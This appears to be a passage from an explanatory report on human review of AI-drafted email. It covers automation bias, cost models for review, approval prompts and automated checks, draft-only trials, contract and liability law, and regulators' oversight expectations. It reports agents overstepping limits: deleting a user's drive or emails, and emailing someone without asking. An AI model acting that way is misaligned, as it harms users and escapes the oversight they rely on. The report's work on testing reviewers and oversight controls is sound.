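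| Better instructions for the drafting model | Tested for use of drafts, not for errors caught |
| More reviewers | Failed at Citibank, where all three misread the screen |
| Looking up citations by software | Tools exist, but their effect on filings is unknown |
| Highlighted recipients and sums | Proposed |
| Sources beside the draft | Proposed, with a warning from *Looks Fine to Me* |
| A fact that the reviewer must enter | Proposed |
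| Training and monitoring | Proposed |

The automated check had the strongest result. In Anthropic's experiment, the software blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people blocked 143, of which the software also blocked 137. Having a person review every command in addition to the software would therefore have raised the total by only 6, to 943. The other 110 commands got past both.

Software may not judge a refund letter as well as it judged the commands, which were recognisably dangerous in themselves. The text comparison in the draft record suits the $480 error better, but it must rarely give warnings. If every refund that includes postage triggers one, the owner will soon dismiss warnings as automatically as she approves drafts.

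Fewer approval requests should reduce habituation, but Anthropic's figures suggest that the benefit is limited. Even early in a session, when the testers were fresh, they approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. A shop that asked its owner about five replies a day instead of fifty would get more of her attention for each one, but she might still not check the sum. At the New York hospitals, use of the drafts rose from 12 to 20 per cent after staff refined the drafting model's instructions, but this could mean either that the drafts improved or that readers trusted them more.

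Highlighting the recipient and the sum is easy, and the Revlon payment is a good argument for doing it, because the warning there left out the figure that mattered. But the designer has to know in advance what matters. Putting "$480" in bold makes the owner look at the number, but "$480 (order total: $48)" also shows her that it is wrong. Showing whole sources beside the draft is less certain to work. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* sometimes misinterpreted evidence of a defect that was in front of them, so a page with the complaint, the order and the customer list might just give the owner more to skim.

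A forced edit requires the reviewer to change the draft before she can send it. If the software accepts any change, she can just add a comma. Leaving the amount blank for her to fill in from the order would be more useful, because she would have to find out what the shop owes. The software can then compare her figure with the agent's and show her any difference. This takes time on every refund, so it makes sense only for the few fields where a mistake is expensive. As far as we know, nobody has tested this method on AI-drafted mail.

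Free Law Project, which published Hicks's guide, offers free tools that check citations in court filings against real court records, and Charlotin has also built a checker. By LawDistrict's breakdown, such software could in principle find the 53 per cent of errors that are invented cases, and a text search could find many of the 20 per cent that are false quotations. A person would still have to read the judgments to catch the remaining errors, which are wrong descriptions. But if a checker finds no errors, a lawyer might be less inclined to read the judgments, which would be another case of automation bias.

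Danielle Bitterman, who co-wrote the Boston study, told TechTarget that a human in the loop is essential in medicine but "isn't a single solution". She called for systems that monitor the quality of language models and for training clinicians to supervise them. *Let the Agent Do It* recommends that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and make important actions easier to review without constant interruption. Both sets of recommendations are sensible, but neither comes with a measurement of its effect on errors.

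A business can use Anthropic's method on a small scale to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch. The software occasionally puts a deliberately wrong draft in the queue and records whether the owner stops it. This also makes errors slightly less rare, which may keep her looking for them. The test is safe with the execution route, because the software can refuse to send a planted draft even if she approves it. With a pre-filled compose window, her mail program would send the planted draft to a real customer if she missed the error.

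## When is it better to let the agent send by itself?

Automated sending is better when the errors a reviewer would catch cost less than the review. For the shop, that is probably true of meeting reminders and replies to questions about opening hours, but not of refunds. The owner can work out which tasks to automate from four numbers, though two are easy to get wrong: the share of errors she catches and the average loss from an error.

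### The case for sending without review

Suppose a customer writes at nine on a Saturday morning to ask whether the shop closes at five. The agent drafts the right answer within a minute, but the owner is busy at the counter and doesn't open her drafts until six, when the answer is useless. If she gets 50 messages a day and spends a minute reviewing each draft, she also loses 50 minutes a day, mostly on replies where a mistake would at worst cause a wasted trip.

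Having to approve routine messages may make a person worse at reviewing the others. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or hurried approval requests can slow the work down and lower the quality of review. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

People who get too many approval requests also switch them off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off altogether. Anthropic published these figures to promote its automated check, and they concern programmers, but the risk for a shop is similar, because an owner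 who turns off approval to avoid requests about reminders also stops being asked about refunds.

An owner who approves everything without reading it gains little from the approval step. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, an agent is more autonomous in practice than its owner's policy states. The owner already has something close to automated sending, but customers wait longer because each message is held for approval.

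Published advice conflicts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, including emails. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people cannot approve each action as agents take on longer tasks. It proposes matching oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval for agents that have proved reliable.

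A rule that covers every email prevents anyone from mistaking a dangerous message for a routine one, but it makes the owner spend as much effort on a reply about closing time as on a refund.

### A break-even rule for review

Four numbers decide whether reviewing a type of message pays:

- *p* is the error rate, the share of the agent's messages that would cause a loss if sent.
- *L* is the average loss from one such message, including the cost of putting it right.
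- *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects.
- *c* is the cost of reviewing one message, including the cost of delay.

Without review, the expected loss per message is *p* × *L*. With review, it falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, but the shop pays *c*. Review therefore pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The cost *c* includes both the reviewer's effort and the wait for an answer, as in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which models agents that put questions to a busy person. If a person has probability *a* of being free in any hour, the expected wait is 1/*a* hours. Suppose a review takes the shop's owner a minute, worth $0.50, and each hour of delay costs $0.10 in lost goodwill. If she has a one in five chance of being free in any hour, the average wait is five hours, so *c* is $0.50 + 5 × $0.10 = $1.

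If a review costs $1, the error rate is 2 per cent and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors, the break-even loss per error is $1 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or about $83. If she catches only 30 per cent, it is about $167. The doctors who reviewed drafted replies to patients caught about a third of errors, so the higher figure may be more realistic.

The table applies the rule to three invented errors, with *p* at 2 per cent and *c* at $1.

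| Error | Loss | Saving from review if *d* = 0.6 | Saving if *d* = 0.3 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong closing time | $5 | $0.06 | $0.03 | Send |
| Wrong delivery date | $120 | $1.44 | $0.72 | Depends on the reviewer |
| Refund of $480 instead of $48 | $432 | $5.18 | $2.59 | Review |

Checking each reply about closing times, at a cost of $1, is worthwhile only if the agent gets at least a third of them wrong. The refund is worth reviewing even if the owner misses most errors.

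If a check catches too few errors to justify its cost, the shop may have a cheaper one available. Suppose software that compares the sum in a draft with the order costs one cent per message and catches half the errors. Its break-even loss is $1, so the shop should run it on nearly every message, including those that no person reads.

### Where the rule misleads

An average loss estimated from experience can miss a rare disaster. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 errors cost $20 each, and the other one sends out the customer file and costs $500,000. The true average is about $520, far above the break-even point. But a shop that sends fifty messages a day with a 2 per cent error rate makes about one error a day, so the owner could easily go two years without seeing the expensive one. She would estimate *L* at $20 and conclude that review was a waste of money.

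A correct estimate of the average cost isn't enough if one loss would close the shop. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore adds a separate limit to its cost calculation: the probability of a loss above some severe level *H* must not exceed a small number *ε*. A few weeks of ordinary messages can't show whether an agent meets a limit of, say, one in a million. It is easier to make the disaster impossible, for example by removing the ability to attach files from any agent that sends automatically.

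The rule also fails when one error reaches many people. Suppose the agent announces a sale to 400 customers and gets the date wrong. Each wrong email might cost the shop $5, which is too little to justify reviewing it, but all 400 would cost $2,000. The owner can check the shared text once for $1, which saves $24 on average at the same error and catch rates. She should apply the rule to each text the agent composes rather than to each email the shop sends.

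Errors can spread between messages too. If the agent promises Joanne $480 and later reads that promise in the thread, it may treat the sum as settled and repeat it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a formula for the cost per action when an agent takes a share *a* of its actions without review (a different *a* from the one above):

*T*(*a*) = *c*ᵣ(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*).

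Here *c*ᵣ is the cost of one review, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* measures how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread, *β* is 0 and the lowest-cost policy is to review every action when *h* exceeds *c*ᵣ and none otherwise. If they do spread, reviewing only some actions can have the lowest cost. In the book's examples, an agent should take 78 per cent of its actions without review when the expected harm is about a third of the review cost, but only 8 per cent when the harm is 80 per cent of that cost.

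These percentages come from a conceptual model, not from data. The formula also sets *d* at 1, meaning that a reviewed action does no harm, which makes review look better than it is. It treats all actions alike, but an owner who wants to review a fifth of her mail should pick the messages where an error would do the most harm.

Finally, the owner's catch rate, *d*, may fall as errors become rarer. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the owner still caught 60 per cent of errors, the break-even loss would rise from $83 to $333. But if she has grown used to good drafts and catches only 20 per cent, it rises to $1,000. If she relied on a catch rate measured when the agent was worse, she would keep reviewing drafts even when the reviews no longer saved enough to justify their cost.

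The rule also leaves out a possible benefit of sending reminders automatically. With fewer messages to review, the owner may catch more errors in refunds.

### LookOut, an assistant that could act, ask or wait

Researchers worked on this choice long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that helped people schedule meetings from their email in Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked her whether she did, or filled in a calendar entry for her to correct and save.

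The estimate came from a text classifier that Horvitz's team had first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. To turn the estimate into a decision, LookOut gave each possible outcome a value, or utility, between 0 and 1. The expected utility of acting, with *q* as the probability that the user wants an appointment, is

*q* × (value of wanted help) + (1 − *q*) × (value of unwanted help).

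LookOut made the same calculation for asking and for doing nothing, then chose the option with the highest result. These values are invented for illustration:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Do nothing | 0.40 | 0.80 |

With these values, LookOut would do nothing if *q* was below 25 per cent, ask if it was between 25 and 75 per cent, and act if it was above 75 per cent. At exactly 75 per cent, asking and acting both have an expected utility of 0.80.

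The thresholds change with the situation. An unwanted window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else. If this lowers the value of an unwanted window from 0.20 to 0, LookOut needs a probability of about 81 per cent that the user wants the action before it acts. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves.

LookOut is a useful model for mail agents, but its most drastic action was to open a form on the user's screen, which is equivalent to a mail agent writing a draft. A wrong email to a customer can do much more damage than an unwanted form. If unwanted action had a value of −10 on the same scale, LookOut would need a probability of almost 99 per cent that the user wanted the action before it acted rather than asked. *Proactive Service Agents* treats drafting as a separate option, so its agents can stay silent, ask, assist with something the user can reject,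 or act.

LookOut also treated silence as a refusal, whereas a system that sends a message unless somebody objects treats it as consent. If the user didn't answer LookOut's question, it waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

Reviewers can be wrong, although Horvitz assumed that users know what they want. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) accounts for such errors. It models a robot that has failed at a task and can either try its own repair or ask a person first. The person answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, gives no useful information 15 per cent of the time and is wrong 5 per cent of the time. In the paper's example, the robot should ask if it is less than about 59 per cent sure of its diagnosis. If the penalty for asking doubles, that threshold falls to 24 per cent.

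A shop owner can likewise spoil a good draft, for example by "correcting" a $53 refund to $48 because she forgot the postage. If she does this to a share *e* of the correct drafts, and her errors cost as much as the agent's, the saving from review shrinks to

[*p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *e*] × *L*.

With the earlier figures and *e* at 1 per cent, the break-even loss rises from $83 to about $455. Good drafts outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so even a small rate of wrong corrections can cancel most of the benefit of review. The 1 per cent is a guess. A business that measures its reviewers should count the good drafts they damage as well as the errors they catch.

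### What Anthropic found about agents in use

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, provides the most evidence on how much people let agents do alone. It covers Claude Code sessions and 998,481 tool calls, of which 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. About 80 per cent of all the tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way.

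When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. They could still miss some involvement, because some customers may have people review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The estimates also count any action with a person "involved in some way", which is a much weaker condition than a person having approved the action.

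Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

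That is plausible, but approval was the default setting, so some users may just have taken time to change it. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

Watching an agent and interrupting its mistakes works better for programming than for email. A programmer who sees the agent edit the wrong file can stop it and restore the file. An email goes out in a single tool call, so by the time the owner sees the wrong name, the recipient already has the message. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes consulting a person only after an irreversible action as notification rather than control. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and review it before release.

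The study supports a selective gate for agents in general. If only 0.8 per cent of calls are irreversible, gating those would stop an agent about once in every 125 calls, which is far less tiresome than approving every call. Anthropic advises against rules requiring people to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anything safer.

A mail agent would need approval more often than Anthropic's data suggests, because nearly half of the calls in that data came from software engineering, with its long runs of file edits. The shop's agent searches the mailbox, reads the thread, opens the order, checks the customer list and sends a reply. One call in five is irreversible, 25 times the 0.8 per cent in Anthropic's data. Every completed reply includes that call, so a gate on irreversible calls would bring the owner all fifty messages a day. The replayed runs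 in Waghmare and Sufi's study also suggest a heavier burden than 0.8 per cent implies, since such a gate would have produced about 1.6 questions per run. To reduce the burden, the owner has to sort messages by how much harm an error would do.

Software companies are making some of these choices for their users. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans. Where that covers Gmail, Claude's automated check could now decide which emails an owner sees if she never changed a setting. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live computer systems. Users were divided when Claude first became able to send Gmail messages, according to TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*.

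### Options between full review and free sending

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common patterns: approval before each important action, review afterwards, and escalation, in which the agent works alone until a warning sign appears. Escalation lets a shop send routine replies automatically and hold the rest.

Perera, in *Human-in-the-Loop Agents*, builds a small version for AgentMail. The model writes a reply and flags it if it touches on a sensitive topic, promises something irreversible, or goes to a new or outside recipient. Ordinary code then saves the reply as a draft if any flag is set or the recipient isn't a known contact, and sends it otherwise. In a three-email demonstration, the program held replies about a refund and a fee waiver. It tried to send its answer to a simple question, but AgentMail's list of permitted recipients blocked it until Perera's team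 added the address.

Three emails are enough to show that the program runs, but too few to show that it sorts messages reliably. Two of its tests for risky content rely on the model's judgement of its own reply, so if the model fails to flag a promise of a refund, the program could send it. A shop could add a check in code that holds any message containing a sum of money.

Other measures can limit the damage from whatever goes out without approval. They differ in what they would do about the $480 reply:

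| Measure | What it limits | The $480 reply to Joanne Pruitt |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Errors that somebody notices in time | Goes out unless the owner cancels it |
| Approved recipients | Mail to strangers | Goes out, because she is a customer |
| Fixed templates | Wrong wording and figures | Promises the sum in the order, but may still go to Joanne |
| Volume cap | The number of errors per hour | Goes out |
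| Sampling | How long a fault continues | Goes out, and the owner may find it later |
| Draft-only trial | Agents that aren't ready to send | Stays a draft |

With delayed release, the software tells the owner about a message, waits for a set time and sends it unless she presses Cancel. Suppose it waits half an hour and she looks at 40 per cent of the messages in that time. If she catches 60 per cent of the errors in those, she stops 24 per cent of all errors. Per message, the delay costs $0.05 and her time averages $0.20, so *c* is $0.25 instead of $1.

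With a 2 per cent error rate, immediate sending is cheapest when a mistake loses less than about $52, delayed release between $52 and $104, and full review above that. The middle range depends on invented figures, but it shows why delayed release can make sense for moderately costly mistakes. Delayed release works only while somebody is watching. If the owner is ill for a day, every message goes out unread. The software should count only her working hours towards the delay, and if a message triggers a warning, hold it until she answers.

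Limiting an agent to approved recipients works best for mail within a business. Nylas suggests allowing the business's own domain and keeping a separate list of people, such as executives and journalists, who must never receive automated mail. These lists restrict who can receive a message, but the message itself can still be wrong.

With fixed templates, the agent only chooses which standard text to send, and ordinary code fills in the name, date or sum from the shop's records. The model never writes the number, so it can't turn $48 into $480. Someone still has to check each template carefully, because a mistake in one is repeated in every message that uses it.

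A volume cap limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Nylas proposes starting points of 50 messages an hour and 200 a day. At 50 an hour, the shop risks at most $250 an hour if each message could cost $5, and $21,600 if each could promise $432 too much. The cap can also be too high for a small business. An early version of Perera's program treated 63 old test emails as new work, and a limit of 50 an hour would have let most of the replies go out in the first hour. Nylas recommends only five an hour on the first day, along with a switch that lets anyone stop all sending within seconds.

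Sampling, in which the owner reads some messages after they have gone out, is good at revealing a sudden fault but poor at finding rare mistakes. Suppose she reads five of the fifty messages each day and catches 60 per cent of the errors in them. If a new price list causes errors in a fifth of the agent's replies, she has about a 47 per cent chance of noticing on the first day and 72 per cent by the end of the second. At the usual 2 per cent error rate, she would notice an error on only about one day in seventeen.

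### A trial before the agent may send

Nylas advises running an agent in draft-only mode for at least 14 days, and keeping human review if even one draft in that time would have been wrong to send. Before the agent sends anything, the business should also check at least 100 messages, comparing what the agent would have sent with what a person would have approved. Nylas would allow automated sending only for narrow, routine mail such as order confirmations, and never for money, contracts or legal positions.

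A 14-day trial is sensible, but how much evidence it provides depends on how many messages the shop sends. At fifty messages a day, the trial would produce 700 drafts, but at five a day it would produce only 70. An agent with a 2 per cent error rate has a 24 per cent chance of getting through 70 messages without an error, and a 13 per cent chance of getting through 100. The shop would need about 300 messages without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent.

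Those figures hold only if the reviewer notices every error. If she catches only a third, an agent with a 2 per cent error rate has an even chance of sending 100 messages without her finding a mistake. During the trial, she should therefore check each draft against the order and the complaint. This takes longer than everyday review but is only needed for a few weeks.

Setting a separate standard for each type of message makes more sense than demanding no errors across the board. That demand is too strict for messages where a mistake costs $5, since the break-even rule would allow a 2 per cent error rate there. It is too weak for refunds, because a fortnight without errors is little evidence about rare, expensive mistakes. Perera similarly recommends giving the agent more freedom in a category only once reviewers consistently approve its replies there without changes. An owner who has stopped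 reading the replies would produce the same record, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests planting wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice.

The error rate from a trial also applies only to the agent that was tested. If the shop switches to a new model, rewrites the instructions or changes its refund policy, that rate may no longer hold, and the agent should go back to drafting until the owner has measured the rate again.

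## Who is responsible for a message that an agent drafted or sent?

The person or firm that uses an agent is usually responsible for the messages it drafts, whether a person or the software sends them. Having a human send the message helps show who decided to send it, but can also shift blame onto an employee who had little chance of noticing an error before pressing Send.

### When software can make a contract

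In the United States, the main rules are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that has legal force only in states that have enacted it. Every state except New York has done so, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing. A program and a person can also form one. Contracts normally require intention. According to the official comments, that intention comes from how people program and use the machine.

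Section 9 covers whose act a message is. Suppose the shop orders mugs from a supplier by email. The order counts as the owner's whether she types it, an employee types it for her, or her software sends it when stock runs low.

The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules. They expected that later programs might act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. A language model that chooses its own wording is a harder case than a stock program, but the reasoning still seems to apply, because the shop chose to use the model.

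Under UETA, ordinary contract law decides whether a particular message is binding. The promise of $480 to Joanne Pruitt may well not be binding, since she gave nothing in return and had never complained, so she had reason to suspect a mistake. A plausible wrong price is riskier for the shop. If the agent offers Joan Pruitt a $400 coat for $340 and she accepts, the shop will probably have to honour the price because she has no reason to doubt it.

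### Who can get out of a mistake

Section 10 of UETA has two special rules on errors. One applies when both sides have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. Suppose the shop and its supplier agree that orders will give each quantity in figures and in words, and that the supplier will compare the two. If the shop's order contains "1000" and "one hundred", and the supplier ships 1,000 mugs without comparing them, the shop can avoid the order.

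The other rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. Say Joan orders ten mugs when she wants one, and the shop's agent accepts immediately. If the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can avoid the order, provided that she:

- promptly tells the shop about the mistake and that she didn't mean to order ten
- takes reasonable steps to return the mugs, or destroys them if the shop asks her to
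- hasn't used the mugs or benefited from them.

If the agent had first asked her to confirm "ten mugs, $120", this rule wouldn't apply, and she would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. The shop can't remove her protection in its terms and conditions.

The rule therefore depends on whether the customer, not the shop owner, had a chance to check. It doesn't help a shop whose own agent gets something wrong. Under the official comments, that is a system error, governed by the agreed procedure, if there is one, or otherwise by the general law of mistake.

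A human final step at the shop could take away Joan's special protection, because if the owner reads the order and sends the acceptance herself, Joan probably hasn't dealt with an electronic agent. The drafters reasoned that two people are more likely to correct an error before either acts on it, but this is less convincing when one of them approves fifty messages a day.

### The United Nations model law

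UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has legal force only in countries that enact it, but it deals more directly with unpredictable software than UETA does.

Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on whom an automated message is attributed to. Otherwise, it is attributed to the person who uses the system to send such messages, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists factors that help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The company that runs the software isn't automatically that person, although the user may have a separate claim against it.

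Article 7 identifies only the person behind the message. Other law determines whether that person has to pay.

Article 8, which countries can leave out, lets a sender disown some messages. The recipient can't rely on an automated action if the sender couldn't reasonably have expected it and the recipient knew or should have known that the sender didn't expect it. Joan paid $48, so she should probably realise that a refund of $480 is a mistake. But the shop also has to show that it couldn't reasonably have expected the error, which may be difficult because language models are widely known to get figures wrong.

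If the owner read the $480 reply and sent it herself, Article 8 probably wouldn't help her, since a person carried out the action. She could still argue ordinary mistake. A human final step may therefore be a disadvantage for a business that wants to disown a message.

Businesses that deal with each other through agents can agree in advance how to handle these risks. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a May 2026 draft of standard terms that build on the model law. The European Law Institute had not adopted the draft as its position.

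### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A false statement can cost a firm money even if it doesn't create a contract. The best-known example involving a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but the airline would not refund the difference.

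Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

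The decision is a useful illustration but a weak precedent. The tribunal isn't a court, as Business Law Today notes, and it hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners' *It was my chatbot not me*. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. Air Canada also didn't submit the contract terms it relied on, so a company with better evidence might have a stronger defence.

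If Joanne bought a $400 coat because of the shop's promise, she could try a similar argument. She would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on a refund for a complaint she had never made, which is harder than showing that it was reasonable to rely on an airline's account of its own fares.

Because the test is reasonable care, checking messages before they go out could help a shop's defence, but it might also weaken it. An owner who had the $48 order open and still sent the $480 promise could look more careless than one whose software had failed in an unusual way.

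### What pressing Send shows, and who gets the blame

An approval record can show that a named person released a particular version of a message, which helps when a customer disputes an order or an employee denies sending something. Under UETA, any kind of evidence can show whose act a message was, including evidence from a security procedure. A name at the end of an email can also count as a signature if the person intended it as one, and deliberately pressing Send helps to show that intention.

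The record can also make a badly designed process look like one person's mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

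Suppose the shop grows and gives an employee an hour a day to approve 200 replies, which leaves 18 seconds for each, less than the half minute it takes to open an order. His screen shows only the reply, and his manager complains whenever he holds one back. If he approves the $480 promise, the log will show his name but not the manager's, although the manager made the mistake likely.

A human final step can also protect the agent's supplier, which can point out that the customer pressed Send. Users may readily accept the blame. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) recounts that Summer Yue called the loss of her emails a "rookie mistake". It also describes a photographer who accepted part of the blame, for trusting the agent too much, after Google's Antigravity reportedly deleted everything on his hard drive. Both cases involved deletion rather than sending. The users' self-criticism has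 some basis, since both chose to give an agent access, but it leaves out the developers' share of the responsibility.

The objection is strongest against a final step that is only a formality. A person can fairly take responsibility for a message if she has:

- **Time:** enough to compare the draft with the facts, at the volume she actually handles.
- **Information:** the order and the complaint, not only the finished reply.
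- **Authority to refuse:** the power to hold the message back without being punished for it.

The employee has none of these three. A shop owner who works alone may have all of them, because she sets her own workload and can open any order. Most lawyers who filed invented citations also had them, since they could have looked up the cases and declined to file.

Even under these conditions, a reviewer may miss an error. Doctors in the Baltimore and Washington experiment missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, so one missed error is weak evidence that a reviewer was careless. A business that relies on review alone accepts that some messages will go out with errors, and should expect to bear the cost itself.

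Dividing responsibility by task makes it harder to leave all of it to the last person. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes how PwC Singapore does this for agents that draft reports. The people who use a report review and approve its text, the developers maintain the guardrails, and the manager in charge of the use case must ensure suitable human oversight. In the shop, the same division would make the manager responsible for the employee having 18 seconds, and the employee responsible for how he used them.

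### Approving a message and approving a policy

An owner who reads Joan's reply and sends it has approved that reply. If she instead lets the agent send refund promises of up to $50 whenever the sum matches the order, she has approved a policy and may never see the messages sent under it.

She still answers to customers for those messages, but she approved only the policy behind them. If the policy was sensible and a bug let a $480 promise through, whoever built or tested the software is at fault. If she allowed refunds of any size because approvals were tiresome, the policy was the mistake. The log should therefore record "sent under refund policy 3", along with who approved the policy and when, rather than "approved by owner".

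With some approval buttons, a user may think she has allowed one action when she has set a rule for many. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, as IMDA describes it, approval to edit files lasts for the session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command looks suspicious, even if it matches a pattern the user has allowed. A mail agent could also ask again when a routine reply suddenly includes an attachment or a new bank account.

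### What official texts ask for

Official texts differ in how binding they are as well as in what they ask for.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Law, but the duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary, version 1.5, May 2026 |
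| UK data protection law | Organisations that use personal data | In force |
| The UK regulator's guidance on agents | The same organisations | Due in spring 2027 |

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement resembles the conditions for fair responsibility above.

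The AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every email. An agent that answers customer complaints for a shop wouldn't normally be high-risk, while one that ranks job applicants and emails the rejections probably would be. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

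Singapore's framework, published by IMDA, comes closest to recommending a human step for email. It advises organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval, and gives "sending communications" as an example of an irreversible action. It also says that approval requests should be short but make the risk clear, and that the software should refuse an action by default if nobody is available to approve it. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale.

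IMDA suggests tracking how quickly people respond and how often they reject or change an agent's action, to detect when they approve without reading. Like the approval rates for Claude Code, these figures are only a warning sign.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took the position in January 2026 that organisations remain responsible for the agents they use, according to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026). On 8 October, the ICO opened a call for evidence that also set out its current expectations. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to set approval thresholds in proportion to the risk. It also suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions.

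The call closed on 20 November. Writing for the ICO, Malcolm (2026) says in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that guidance should follow in spring 2027. Until then, organisations have to apply the existing law without detailed guidance on agents.

Stricter rules apply to some automated decisions. The ICO published draft guidance on these rules in March 2026, after a change in the law. According to Knights' *What new ICO and CMA guidance means for the future*, the rules cover an agent if it makes a decision about someone that has legal or similarly significant effects, and no person is meaningfully involved. A refusal of credit could qualify, unlike a reply about opening hours.

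Pressing Send may not count as meaningful involvement. Suppose software rejects a job applicant, and an employee who has never seen the application sends the rejection letter. The software still made the decision, even though a person executed the final step. Approving a general policy in advance would probably not count either, because nobody considers the individual applicant.

Organisations seem to find this distinction difficult. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers and concluded that many who automate recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also noted that practice on meaningful human involvement was inconsistent.

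### Whose name the message carries

When Joan receives an email from the owner's account, with the owner's name and address on it, she will assume that the owner wrote it, or at least chose to send it. If an agent sent it without the owner's knowledge, that assumption is false, even if every fact in the email is correct.

An agent can instead have its own address. Instinct, the assistant that emailed someone for Katie Jacobs Stanton without asking, gave its agents separate addresses in September 2026. An agent can still send a message on a user's behalf from such an address, but the message isn't presented as the user's own words.

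Separate addresses also have practical advantages. The agent doesn't need permission to send from the owner's account, and the owner can shut down the agent's address without losing her own. The log can show which messages came from the agent. Separate addresses also fit IMDA's advice to give each agent a unique identity, link it to a person or department, and record whether it acted independently or for a particular user. But customers may ignore mail from an unfamiliar address or mistake it for fraud.

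If the shop's agent promises a refund from its own address, the shop is still responsible for the promise, because a separate address doesn't make the agent a separate legal person. Air Canada was similarly held responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

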